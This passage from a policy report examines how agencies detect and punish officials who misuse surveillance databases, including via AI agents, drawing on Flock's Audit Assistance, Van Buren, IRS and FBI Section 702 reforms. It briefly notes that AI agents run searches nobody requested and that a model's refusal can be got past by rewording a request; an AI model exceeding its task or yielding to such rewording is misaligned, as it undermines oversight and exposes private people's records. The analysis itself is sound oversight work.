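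The same rule would miss the two Hall County investigators who lost their jobs, one over two searches and the other over four. An agency could lower the limit to two, but then the software would flag everybody who checked a witness's address again before a trial. The rule would also still miss a curious official who looks up 50 neighbors once each, though a check against the case file might show that none of them is connected to a case.

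To recognize a single improper look-up, the software needs some information about the official's private life. It could check searches against the spouses, emergency contacts and past addresses in personnel records. Those records mostly omit former partners, and staff may reasonably object to the agency compiling a list of them. Some targets have no direct connection to the official. Lartey reports that the San Jose officer who tracked a domestic violence victim did so for his cousin, whom she had accused, so nothing in the officer's records would have pointed to her.

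When officials use AI agents, detection software should count how often an official receives information about the same person rather than how often he asks for it, because one instruction can set up months of tracking. Agents also run searches that nobody asked for, which raises the totals of honest staff. If an update made the agent check relatives by default, every investigator might look abnormal compared with the month before. Reviewers would be tempted to raise the limit until the alerts stopped, and could then miss real misuse. Comparing investigators who use the same version of the agent in the same week would avoid much of this problem.

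### Flock's Audit Assistance

The main recent test of such software is Audit Assistance, which Flock launched in April 2026 as a free option for police departments. *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026), a company release in Police Magazine, says the software continuously monitors activity and shows administrators search patterns outside an agency's typical usage. The release describes earlier auditing as "manual, tedious, and reactive". The software looks for patterns such as repeated searches for one license plate and bursts of searches in the middle of the night, according to *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), a Washington Post story published in The Inquirer.

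Typical usage is a risky standard for detecting misuse where misuse is common. If "pretty much everybody" in a department looks up acquaintances, as the fired officer in Niceville claimed, such searches are typical there and may raise no alert. A department with six officers also has too little activity to show what is normal. Comparing each officer with similar officers elsewhere would help with both problems. Flock could do this because it has the logs of thousands of agencies, but it has not said whether it does.

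Police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers, and investigators then arrested them. In July, Flock (2026) called this the first publicly confirmed case in which Audit Assistance had helped identify alleged misconduct. The next month, Savannah fired six police employees after the software pointed to possible misuse (Croft, 2026, *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*). According to Rankin and Lauer, the city accused them of searching for friends and family and of letting an officer from another agency use its cameras. Savannah's mayor said the safeguards had worked.

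These cases are more encouraging than their number suggests. The Savannah searches for friends and family did not obviously come from obsessed stalkers, and the department found them through the software rather than through a victim's complaint. An audit in Conyers, Georgia, likewise found that a dispatch supervisor had allegedly made more than 30 searches for personal reasons between April and July, far fewer than in many stalking cases. Croft does not say whether software or a person spotted the pattern.

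Kentucky's best-known case is weaker evidence for Audit Assistance. *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* (Morales, 2026) reported in August the arrest of a Shively police officer accused of tracking an ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times. Anomaly detection should find this kind of misuse, and the arrest came after the software's launch, but it shouldn't count as a success for the software without evidence that an alert came first. If an alert did expose him, it would also matter how many of the 2,000 searches he had already made.

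When Audit Assistance was optional, most departments left it off. At the start of August 2026, Flock told the Post that roughly one in four agencies had turned it on. Less than two weeks later, the company put the share at about a third of 7,000 law enforcement agencies. The Post's investigation may have prompted some agencies to turn it on, or Flock may have rounded the two figures differently. The company's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said he had hoped state and local lawmakers would force agencies to adopt such features. "And they haven't," he said.

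Langley then announced that every law enforcement customer would have to use Audit Assistance by the end of 2026. That left about 4,700 agencies to add in 20 weeks, or roughly 235 a week, compared with about 140 a week since the launch. As of early December, there appears to be no public figure for how many have joined since August, so outsiders can't tell whether Flock is on course to meet its deadline. Flock can probably enroll the remaining agencies in time, because the feature is already built into the software they use. Getting someone in each agency to open the alerts is harder. The departments that volunteered presumably included many that wanted to look for misuse, and the rest may respond less eagerly. In some small towns, the administrator who receives the alerts is the police chief, who may be the person misusing the system.

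Langley also promised a lockout that would suspend users whose searches met set criteria for abnormal behavior until an administrator had reviewed the searches. The Inquirer reported the same day that Flock was still considering it. The lockout would be the first part of the system to interrupt misuse rather than report it, which could matter more to someone being stalked than any later punishment. But it would also make false alerts more harmful. At the example agency, scoring people once a year would lock out about 40 innocent investigators, some in the middle of urgent cases. Locking people out on every alert from the first task detector would mean 400 lockouts a day, and administrators would soon restore access without reviewing the searches.

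Alerts can be hard to judge, as a case in Milton shows. *Seven Searches in Milton* (2026), published by DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras, describes a detective who lost his job after searching for his wife's plate seven times. His lawyer says there was a medical emergency. The site complains that the system could not tell an emergency from misuse, which is true of any software that has only the search records. A reviewer could check for an emergency call, hospital records or messages from that day, and ask the detective why he did not have a colleague run the search.

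Flock won't disclose what counts as abnormal because, it says, the details would help bad actors avoid detection. This is a fair reason not to publish exact limits, since an officer who knew that, say, 20 searches triggered an alert could stop at 19, although even that would reduce the number of searches in some of the worst stalking cases. But secrecy prevents outsiders from finding flaws, such as a limit set so high that it catches hardly anyone. Flock could show the criteria to an independent evaluator without making them public.

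Audit Assistance covers only what officers do in Flock's system, while British police have a broader model. In its 2019 report *Shining a light on betrayal*, the police inspectorate for England and Wales told forces without an effective system for monitoring their computers and handheld devices to get one as soon as reasonably practicable. The report concerned officers who abuse their position for sexual purposes, often with vulnerable women they meet through their work. Monitoring a whole device can show an officer reading a woman's crime report, looking up her address and messaging her, whereas each system's own log would record only one of these actions. An AI agent that works across many databases needs equally broad monitoring. However, monitoring everything on a work device intrudes more on honest staff, and it still doesn't cover personal phones.

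### Finding out how much an audit misses

Langley treats the arrests as proof that Flock's safeguards work. In *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, the ACLU replies that nobody can conclude this without knowing how many officers misuse the system. The tools might be catching 95 percent of violators or only 5 percent. If they had exposed 50 officers, about three others would have gone undetected at the higher rate, compared with 950 at the lower one.

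The ACLU is right about this. The rise in cases since April does not prove that the tool works, because journalists, victims and police chiefs were also looking harder for misuse in those months. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project told the Post that the tool should not replace human auditing until there is evidence it works. The ACLU wants an independent evaluation, which could be done in several ways.

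The easiest test is to run the software on old logs from known cases. The Post found 46 cases involving Flock, and most of the searches in them probably took place before Audit Assistance existed. An evaluator could feed in each department's log and record whether the software flagged the officer, and after how many searches. The test would probably overstate how well the software detects misuse, because officers who searched hundreds of times are overrepresented among known cases. If the software still missed many of these officers, that would be strong evidence that it works poorly.

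Planted tests can check whether the audit catches misuse that is harder to notice. Testers working for the inspector general run improper tasks through the agency's real systems and keep a sealed list of them. At the example agency, a tester could invent a woman with an address and a car, then ask the agent to find her as a "witness" in an unrelated case. The task goes into the log like any other. Some months later, the inspector general opens the list and counts how many of the tests the audit found.

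The count is most useful if it follows each test through every stage. Suppose the testers plant 100 improper tasks. The software flags 70, reviewers recognize 49 of those as misuse, and supervisors pass 44 on to the inspector general. The audit's overall detection rate is 44 percent, and the agency can see that the software misses the most cases and that very few are lost between the reviewers and the inspector general. With 100 tests, the true rate is probably within about ten percentage points of that figure. With only 20, the margin would be more than 20 points, too wide to tell a mediocre audit from a good one.

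The agency can then correct its count of real misuse. If the audit found 220 improper tasks and its detection rate was 44 percent, the likely total is about 500. This works only if the planted tasks resemble the real ones. Testers who copy only the most notorious cases, with hundreds of searches at 3 a.m., will measure how well the audit catches the offenders who are easiest to catch. They should also include a single look-up with a good cover story, a favor for a cousin, and a nightly report set up with one instruction. Nobody knows how common each type of misuse is, so the agency should report a separate detection rate for each.

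Testers need to protect innocent staff too. If they used a real investigator's account without telling her, she could face an accusation before anyone opened the sealed list. They should use accounts created for the tests, give them ordinary work histories so that reviewers can't tell they are fake, and let the inspector general stop any resulting inquiry before it reaches a disciplinary office.

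A decoy record is a simpler kind of test that also catches real offenders. The agency adds a file on an invented person whom no investigator has a reason to look up, such as a fictional actor with a local address, and follows up on any search for that person. Decoys can catch officials who are curious about famous people, but not an official who wants his ex-wife's address, because he already knows which record he wants.

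Comparing two independent sources can also give an estimate of the total number of misusers. Suppose victims' complaints identify eight misusers and the software identifies 12, with four people on both lists. The software found half of the misusers victims reported. If it finds half of all misusers, the total is about 24. The two lists name 16 people, so about eight remain unknown. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. For misuse, the estimate will usually be too low, because an officer who searches constantly and taunts his victim is likely to appear on both lists, while one who searches rarely and tells no one is likely to appear on neither.

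There appears to be no published planted test of any police or intelligence agency's log audit, nor any independent evaluation of Audit Assistance.

### What outsiders can find in published logs

Outsiders have often been the most eager readers of the logs. On the site Have I Been Flocked, the woman in the Braselton police chief's case learned how often he had searched for her. The site depends on an unusual feature of Flock's records. The company said in 2025 that it kept every search in the audit trail of each agency whose cameras the search covered. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) quotes a log entry for a Houston police search that covered 5,888 camera networks. If any one of the agencies involved released its log under a public-records law, the search could become public even if the officer's department refused to release its own.

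That route narrowed in December 2025, when Flock removed license plates, vehicle descriptions and officers' names from these shared logs. Colwell, the Flock executive who announced the change to customers, said it would "protect active investigations and ensure officer safety". Van Pelt, who writes for Have I Been Flocked, regards it as an attempt to prevent oversight. Flock's reason has some merit, because a drug dealer could use the site to find out whether police were looking for his car. But the change also keeps a police department from noticing when another department's officer searches its cameras for the same woman every night. Agencies could protect most investigations by withholding only searches tied to a verified case.

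Fewer outside discoveries after 2025 would therefore not mean less misuse. The published records also have gaps. Have I Been Flocked's *Data update* (2026) reports that the logs from Dunwoody, Georgia, are incomplete for five months of 2025. Recorded searches by the city's own officers fell from 6,872 in February to 2,320 in December. The logs don't show whether officers searched less, the logging changed, or officers moved to another Flock product whose searches don't appear in the regular log. Someone who looks up her plate on the site and finds nothing can't be sure that nobody searched for it.

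An agency could hardly publish its AI agents' logs in the same way, because an instruction to an agent may reveal far more to a stranger than a plate number does, such as a witness's name, her date of birth and the reason she is afraid. The agency could instead publish figures about the audit, such as how many tasks had no link to a case, how many alerts reviewers opened, how long they took, and how many planted tests they found. A journalist could then at least distinguish an agency that catches half of its misusers from one that isn't looking for them.

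## Discipline, prosecution and notice to victims

Detecting misuse does little good if the official keeps his login and his job, and it deters officials only if they expect consequences. The agency has to cut off the official's access, establish what he did, impose a proportionate penalty, and tell the person whose records he searched.

The agency should cut off the official's access first, because this takes minutes and can be reversed if the official turns out to be innocent. An investigator who has told an AI agent to report a car's location every evening might keep receiving the reports after losing his database account, so the agency also has to cancel his standing tasks and every token that carries his authority.

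Investigators should copy the stored instructions and queries before the official knows about the inquiry, then ask him to explain them. They also need to check the case file and speak to the people who work on the case to find out whether he had a proper reason.

Penalties are harder to get right. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) policy generally requires managers to propose removal for every willful violation, according to GAO. A uniform rule makes it harder for managers to protect a favored employee, but employees may hesitate to report a colleague who looked at a record once out of curiosity if they know he could be fired for it. Penalties that escalate, as the FBI's now do, might draw more reports.

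Some officials resign before they are punished. The Marshall Project reported that the Milwaukee officer accused of more than 170 searches for personal reasons resigned hours before his first court appearance. Several NSA employees resigned before the agency could discipline them. Officials who resign can still be prosecuted. A state can also revoke a former officer's police certification, which makes it harder to get a job in another department. Kansas did this to the lieutenant who tracked his ex-wife.

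### Van Buren v. United States

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, does not cover most cases in which officials misuse databases they are allowed to access.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a local man, Andrew Albo, for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and took the recording to the sheriff's office. It reached the FBI, which decided to see how far Van Buren would go for money. On the FBI's instructions, Albo offered him about $5,000 to look up a license plate that supposedly belonged to a woman Albo had met at a strip club. Albo said he wanted to be sure she wasn't an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login and found an entry that the FBI had created. He had been trained not to use the database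 for personal purposes. A jury convicted him, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

The law punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer, which it defines as using authorized access to obtain information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain". Much of the dispute in the case was about the word "so". Van Buren's lawyers argued that it refers to using a computer that the person may access, the only method the definition mentions. On that reading, an employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X breaks the law by opening Folder X, but not by opening Folder Y, whatever his reason. The government argued that "so" also refers to the circumstances in which the person obtains the information. On its reading, an employee could lawfully open a file in the morning to prepare for a meeting and commit a crime by opening it again in the afternoon to help him apply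 for a job with a competitor.

The court sided with Van Buren, six to three. The majority called the test "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter an area of a computer. It noted that the 1984 version of the law had covered people who used their access for unauthorized purposes, and that Congress had later removed the reference to purpose. It also warned that the government's reading would make criminals of employees who read the news on a work computer. The dissenters, led by Justice Clarence Thomas, replied that a right to use someone else's property normally depends on the circumstances. Their view is closer to ordinary speech, and the majority conceded that it might have had a point if Congress had not defined the phrase.

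The jury had also convicted Van Buren of a form of wire fraud, but an appeals court had already thrown out that conviction on separate grounds.

### When an agent's access limits count in court

In a footnote, the majority left open whether closing a gate requires a technical barrier, such as a database that rejects the official's login, or whether a written policy is enough. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, an article published by the American Constitution Society, describes uncertainty about purely written limits and suggests that courts will read the gate metaphor narrowly.

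Federal prosecutors mostly follow the technical view. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act policy, last updated in May 2022, they may charge a defendant with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas and he had no right to enter the area in question under any conditions. He must also have known the facts that made his access unauthorized. The policy's commentary makes a narrow exception for written rules that bar someone from particular files in all circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that code or configuration set the boundaries.

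An agency that sets up an AI agent is therefore also deciding, perhaps without realizing it, which misuse federal prosecutors can charge. Applied to the example agency, the policy would probably work out like this:

| What the official does | Likely position under the federal policy |
|---|---|
| Gives a false reason to find a former partner's address in a database he may search | No charge, because the gate was up |
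| Gets a tax file through an agent with broad access, although the staff handbook bars him from all tax files | Doubtful, because no technical barrier stopped him |
| Uses a colleague's login to reach tax files that the system blocks for him | Charge possible |
| Searches again after the agency has clearly revoked his access in writing | Charge possible |

The handbook case is another example of the confused deputy problem. If the agent uses the investigator's own permissions and the tax database rejects them, he has to bypass an access control to get the file, and the rejection message is evidence that he knew he wasn't allowed in. If the agent used a service account with broad access, he would have a defense because he could get the file without being rejected or bypassing anything.

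Limits tied to a case are harder to classify. Suppose the system blocks Investigator 0417's search for his former partner because she isn't in any of his cases, so he falsely lists her as a witness in one and the search goes through. His lawyer could argue that the system allowed the search, and prosecutors might doubt that the ban on searching for her address was unconditional, since he may search addresses in general. Checks against the case file should stop more misuse than fixed limits on each job's access, but getting around a fixed limit is probably more clearly a federal crime. The model's refusal is an even weaker legal barrier, because rewording a request can be enough to get past it.

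### Tax records, surveillance and license plates

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* points out that federal prosecutors have other statutes to choose from. The clearest makes it a crime for an IRS employee to willfully inspect a tax return without authorization, even if he never tells anyone what he saw.

Even so, prosecutions are rare, and for tax employees at least, the realistic threat is dismissal. GAO reports that from fiscal year 2012 through 2021, the tax agency's inspector general referred 2,043 cases of suspected snooping or disclosure to the Justice Department, which accepted 35, or about one in 58. The inspector general refers a case only when it has enough evidence to suggest a violation, so weak evidence is unlikely to explain all the refusals. Prosecutors may have thought that losing a job was enough punishment for looking at a neighbor's return.

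The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act makes it a crime for officials to carry out electronic surveillance that the law doesn't authorize. This covers an analyst who taps a lover's phone, but it applies less clearly when the analyst or his AI agent searches messages the government has already collected lawfully.

State laws on license-plate readers often address the user's purpose directly. Georgia's covers anyone who knowingly "requests, uses, obtains, or attempts to obtain" police plate data for any purpose other than law enforcement, and it treats each offense separately. Telling an AI agent to run the search would surely count as a request. It's less clear how many offenses an official commits by giving one instruction that produces 100 nightly reports.

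The Washington Post reported in August 2026 that New York University's Policing Project, which keeps a scorecard of license plate reader laws, had found at least eight states that make misuse a crime. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Automatic License Plate Recognition Systems* (2025) lists 14 jurisdictions with some kind of penalty, but the penalties differ greatly. California and Nebraska provide only for civil damages. New Hampshire penalizes the police agency, which can lose the use of its readers. Alabama's rule provides for officials to investigate misuse but sets no specific penalty.

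Laws that each cover one kind of record work poorly for agents, which can search several kinds at once. With a single instruction, an official might obtain sightings of a woman's license plate, her employer from a tax file and her address from a benefits database. In Georgia, the official could face a state charge for the plate data and a federal charge for the tax data, but obtaining the address, the most dangerous of the three, might break only an agency rule.

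Some towns are trying contract penalties instead. Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb, negotiated penalties of $22,000 to $70,000 for each incident of unauthorized access to its Flock data, according to The Marshall Project. The clause targets outside agencies that get in through Flock's settings and doesn't cover misuse by the town's own police.

English courts faced the question in Van Buren more than 20 years earlier. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), a court held that two police officers had not committed unauthorized access under the Computer Misuse Act when they obtained car details from the police computer for private reasons. The House of Lords criticized the reasoning two years later. Britain also has a data protection offense of knowingly obtaining personal data without the consent of the organization that controls it. This offense suits insider misuse better because it depends on what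 the employer agreed to rather than on whether the computer let the official in. However, the only penalty is a fine.

### The Idaho sheriff

Idaho's plate-reader law bans personal use and makes anyone who misuses the data subject to discipline, administrative penalties and "criminal prosecution, if applicable". The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association counts this as a criminal penalty. The case of the Jerome County sheriff, who had searched for his wife's car, showed that the prosecution clause might have little effect.

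The sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, used Flock license-plate cameras to search for his wife's car more than 700 times between early July and mid-September 2025, labeling the searches "test", according to East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife's vehicle*. A lieutenant noticed in July, and the chief deputy reported the sheriff to the state attorney general. The sheriff said he was checking the system's reliability before a contract decision. In February 2026 the attorney general's office decided not to prosecute because it found too little evidence to prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. The attorney general, Raúl Labrador, later told The Washington Post that Idaho law does not make plate-reader misuse a "standalone crime", and called this a "gap in the law".

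A specific offense would have helped, but prosecutors would still have had to disprove the sheriff's story that he was running a test. They could have pointed out that his office rarely ran tests and normally used county vehicles for them.

The criminal inquiry also delayed the simplest remedy, which was to cut off the sheriff's access. He had searched the cameras of the neighboring Twin Falls police as well, but the chief deputy said he had to wait for the state's investigation to end before he could warn them. When he did, on February 18, Twin Falls cut off the whole sheriff's office. It restored access 48 hours later, after Jerome County had removed the sheriff from the system, adopted a policy it had lacked and handed over its last two audits. The sheriff apparently still had an account seven months after his lieutenant raised concerns. He retired in April.

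His successor, the former chief deputy, has called Idaho's law "very vague" and asked legislators for stronger penalties. He has also decided not to renew the county's camera contract, according to East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff cancels Flock camera contract, redirects funds to deputy salaries*.

### From probation to six years in prison

Convicted officers have received very different sentences. The Washington Post reported these outcomes:

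| Officer | Convicted of | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas | Computer crime and stalking | 18 months of probation |
| Officer in Orange City, Florida | Unauthorized use of computers | Five years of probation and a $618 fine |
| Officer in Niceville, Florida | Computer misuse, stalking and battery | Probation |
| Officer in Pennsylvania | Stalking and official oppression | About 11 months in jail |
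| Former deputy in California | Ten charges, including stalking and unauthorized access to data | Six years in prison |

Both men who were locked up were accused of more than searching. Police said the Pennsylvania officer confronted his wife with a gun, though he disputes their account. Prosecutors said the Californian had followed his former fiancée and hidden a camera in her roommate's bathroom. An officer who tracks someone for months but never confronts her will probably get probation if he is convicted at all.

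Outcomes also differ within a single state. Wisconsin prosecutors have charged at least three officers under a general law against misconduct in office, one of them for five searches. A Wisconsin deputy who searched for a colleague's plate 16 times in one day lost his job but has faced no charges. The colleague told the Post that she stayed indoors for a week and that the lack of punishment had made it harder to move on.

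### A warning email at a hospital

Prosecutions take months or years, but an agency can warn an employee the same evening it detects suspected misuse. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested such a warning at a large academic medical center. From January through July 2018, the hospital's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they weren't treating. That night, 219 of them, chosen at random, received an email saying that they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorized access violated privacy. The other 225 were not contacted. The hospital disciplined nobody until the experiment was over.

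Of the employees who received no email, 90 (40 percent) committed further violations, 326 in total. Only four (2 percent) of those who received an email did so. The warning therefore cut the share of repeat offenders by about 95 percent at almost no cost.

The study, published in *JAMA Network Open*, has weaknesses. It covers one hospital for seven months, and employees flagged in July had little time to offend again. Warned staff may have switched to methods the system couldn't detect, such as asking a colleague. The paper is labeled nonrandomized although it describes a random selection, and its description of the statistics mentions hospitals' unreimbursed Medicaid costs, which seem to belong to a different study. One of its three authors worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. Still, the gap between 40 percent and 2 percent is too large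 for small flaws to explain.

Determined stalkers may be harder to deter with a warning. All but 13 of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group involved the same patient as the first, so the email seems to have worked on people with a continuing interest in someone. But the four employees who ignored it also went back to the same patient. The study doesn't report motives, and an employee worried about a sick relative is easier to stop than one obsessed with an ex. The Braselton police chief kept searching until August 2025, more than a year after he promised his former girlfriend that he would stop.

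Suppose the example agency emails an investigator whenever its stricter detector, which catches half of all improper tasks, flags one of their tasks. On average, each of the ten misusers would get a first email after two improper tasks. If they all stopped then, the yearly total would fall from 500 improper tasks to about 20. If four of them ignored every email, it would fall only to about 212. Honest investigators would each get a mistaken email about once every two years, which they could probably tolerate if it were worded as a request for the reason behind the task and not as an accusation. With the first, more sensitive detector, they would each get about 50 mistaken emails a year and stop reading them.

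A warning can also do harm, because a stalker who learns he is being watched may delete his messages or blame the woman he has been following. An agency could send warning emails only for searches that look like curiosity, and respond to repeated searches for one person by suspending the official's access and opening an inquiry.

### Telling the person who was searched for

A woman whose former partner has looked up her new address may need to move, change her routine or ask a court for protection, but she won't know to do so unless she learns of the search. In Braselton, the judge refused a restraining order because the woman couldn't support her allegations, although the evidence was in her ex-boyfriend's search logs. California lets people harmed by plate-reader misuse sue for at least $2,500, but they can't do so if they never learn of the search. Victims can also help investigators by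 explaining a connection that no database shows. The tax agency's inspector general interviews them as part of its inquiries.

Few officials have a clear duty to notify victims. The IRS must notify taxpayers when it proposes to discipline an employee for improper access, and the government may then owe damages of up to $1,000 for each access, according to Federal News Network. If the duty depends on proposed discipline, an employee might prevent the notice by resigning first. California's breach-notification law covers plate-reader data, but a search by an officer with a valid login may not count as a breach. Florida allows agencies to give people the plate-reader information about themselves, unless it is part of an active criminal investigation, but doesn't require agencies to offer it.

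Victims are also losing the chance to discover misuse for themselves. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, several states have recently blocked public access to license plate reader data, and some have also blocked access to information derived from it. EFF opposed similar bills in Arizona and Connecticut in 2026.

The main objection to notice is that it could ruin live investigations. This is a good reason not to notify everyone officials search for. The example agency would have to send up to 10 million letters a year, including some to suspects who didn't know the police were interested in them. The objection is much weaker against notifying victims of confirmed misuse. An improper search isn't part of a real investigation, so revealing it rarely exposes one. The agency would also have at most 500 victims to notify each year, and usually far fewer,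 since one person is often the target of many searches.

Notifying the victim can endanger the inquiry, because the official may destroy evidence if the victim confronts him. That justifies a short delay while investigators copy the logs and suspend his access. Someone outside his chain of command should have to approve any extension, and the victim should be told at once if there is a risk of violence. The Idaho inquiry kept even a neighboring police department waiting for months, much longer than investigators need to copy logs.

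The agency should contact the victim directly and privately, preferably before the official learns he has been caught, because a letter about a search could reach the wrong person. Nebraska addresses a similar risk by letting registered owners see plate data about their vehicles except when a protection order shields the driver from someone who owns or co-owns the car. The notice should say when the official searched, what he obtained and whether he still has access, and give the victim a contact outside his department. An agent's log makes the notice easier to write because it lists everything the agent returned to him, including records the victim may not have known the government held.

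## How the controls worked at the FBI, 2016 to 2026

No agency appears to have tried all of these controls together on AI agents. The closest example is the FBI, which added controls one by one between 2019 and 2024 to the software its staff use to search intercepted communications. A court, Congress and several watchdogs tracked the results and have published far more about them than police departments have about license-plate searches.

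### Section 702 and searches about Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. American phone and internet companies have to hand over the calls, emails and messages. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. The agencies are not allowed to target Americans, but when an American writes to a target, they collect that message too.

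The FBI gets only a small part of this material, because it may receive only what is relevant to its open national security investigations. In 2025 it received material on about 3 percent of the targets, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The board, a federal watchdog, had too few members to vote on the report, so its staff issued it.

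FBI employees search the material by entering a name, phone number, email address or other term. If the term is likely to identify an American, the search is a "U.S. person query". Every query must meet a three-part standard, which works as a purpose limitation. The employee must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and must design the search to bring up little else. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews these rules every year.

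### What went wrong from 2016

The system seemed to work for several years, but from about 2016 the Justice Department (DOJ) lawyers who review the FBI's queries began to find many more that broke the rules. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2025) describes this history. The lawyers blamed many of the violations on "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. For example, some employees checked whole groups of people for damaging information without considering whether each search was likely to find foreign intelligence.

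A batch tool made these errors much worse. It let an employee run many search terms at once with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper queries. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

The violations continued after the first reforms. In 2020 and 2021 the department's lawyers reported improper queries about people arrested during the 2020 protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court called the FBI's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient".

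### Written reasons

Other agencies with access to the data already required their staff to explain each U.S. person query in writing. The FBI began requiring this in 2019. Users had to label each search term as American or foreign. For American terms, they also had to give a reason, which they could pick from a menu, before opening the results.

In 2021, the court doubted that choosing an option from a menu counted as a statement of facts, and the FBI switched to free text that fall. Some employees still found ways to open the results without entering anything. Since September 2023, employees have had to write the reason for a search before it will run.

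Of the queries that the department's lawyers reviewed, about 9.4 percent failed the three-part standard in 2021, 3.1 percent in 2022, and less than 1 percent in the year after April 2024. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that written reasons had probably contributed to the decline by making employees think about the standard and giving auditors something to check. It did not try to measure the effect of any single reform, because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years.

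Flock did the opposite, replacing free text with a menu after police officers typed entries such as "hehehe". Free text probably worked better at the FBI because lawyers read the entries and asked about them. Most FBI employees were also trying to follow the rule, so reminding them to think about it could change what they did.

### Opting in to the data

Until the summer of 2021, the FBI's main search systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user excluded it. The designers chose this default so that nobody would miss a threat, but it meant that employees often searched intercepted communications without knowing it. In June and August 2021 the FBI reversed the default, so that users had to choose to include the data.

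The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that this had a "major impact" and eliminated most accidental queries. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the FBI ran about 3.17 million U.S. person queries in the first half of 2021 and about 223,000 in the second half, a drop of 93 percent. The new default accounts for only part of the drop, because almost the entire first-half total came from a few large batches in which one user checked potential American victims of a Russian cyber threat.

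The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, created in 2020, provides better evidence. It found that 82 percent of sampled queries from April 2020 through March 2021 met the standard, as did 96 percent of a smaller sample from July 2021 through March 2022. The later period mostly followed the change of default, but it also followed a new rule on batches. Both samples included searches of data collected under other parts of the surveillance act.

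An AI agent that can use every database its official can use resembles the FBI's old system. When the official asks an ordinary question, the agent may search the most sensitive records just because they are available. An agency could require the official to select those records for each task, and the agent should not be able to select them for him.

### Approval for batches and sensitive searches

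In June 2021 the FBI began requiring an attorney's approval for batches of 100 or more queries, and in September 2023 it extended the rule to all batches. From 2019 through 2021, batches had produced tens of thousands of improper queries. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that the department's lawyers, who review every batch, had found only two batch queries that failed the standard since September 2023.

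Part of the improvement came from lower use. FBI staff ran 51 batches in the spring of 2022 and five in the spring of 2025, with none in one winter in between. But the number of queries inside batches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board still counted only a few improper ones. That suggests the approvals also contributed to the improvement. Employees rarely claimed an emergency to avoid the approvals, doing so for three batches in a little over three years, while attorneys approved 243.

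A task given to an AI agent is much like a batch search, since one instruction and one reason can cover many searches. The FBI's experience supports having someone read the instruction before the agent starts searching.

In March 2022 the FBI began requiring approval for sensitive queries. The deputy director, the bureau's second-in-command, must now approve queries about politicians, political organizations and journalists, and an attorney must approve those about religious organizations. In the year after April 2024, the department's lawyers found no sensitive query that failed the standard, although nine lacked the required approval.

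Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, told the inspectors that he had read each request closely, asked whether the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way, and refused several. Another witness remembered "two or three" refusals. Nobody can check these accounts, because the FBI doesn't record the requests it turns down. The inspectors recommended that it start. The FBI replied that this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the inspectors answered that a spreadsheet in the deputy director's office would be enough. The inspectors have the better argument, because without a record of refusals nobody can tell whether an approver reviews requests carefully or signs them all.

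Careful approval was also slow. Several witnesses said that requests for sensitive queries could wait for weeks or months.

### Escalating penalties

The FBI introduced its penalties in June 2023, after members of Congress asked what happened to employees who broke the rules. An employee who makes a negligent query loses access until they repeat their training and meet with an attorney. After a second negligent query within two years, an attorney must approve all the employee's searches for two weeks to a year. A third leads to suspension while a senior official decides whether the employee should keep access. Suspected recklessness or deliberate misuse goes straight to the Inspection Division, which handles misconduct. Since July 2024, people who approve improper queries can face penalties too.

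In the first 17 months, the FBI decided more than 800 matters under these rules. It found negligence in six and referred one employee to the Inspection Division. Most of the others involved mistakes such as typing errors. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General judged that the penalties had probably improved compliance but could not say by how much.

One of the six had labeled an American as a foreigner to see the results without writing a reason. That sounds more like evasion than carelessness, but the FBI treated it as negligence, suspended the employee's access and ordered more training. The query met the three-part standard, which may explain the leniency. Still, someone with a personal motive could use the same trick.

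### Approval and audit of every search about an American

In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which wrote most of the FBI's earlier reforms into law and added two major requirements. A supervisor or attorney had to approve every U.S. person query in advance, except when someone's life or safety was at risk, and the Justice Department had to audit every such query within 180 days. The FBI went further and allowed only attorneys to give this approval. Its Office of Internal Auditing also began to check every query.

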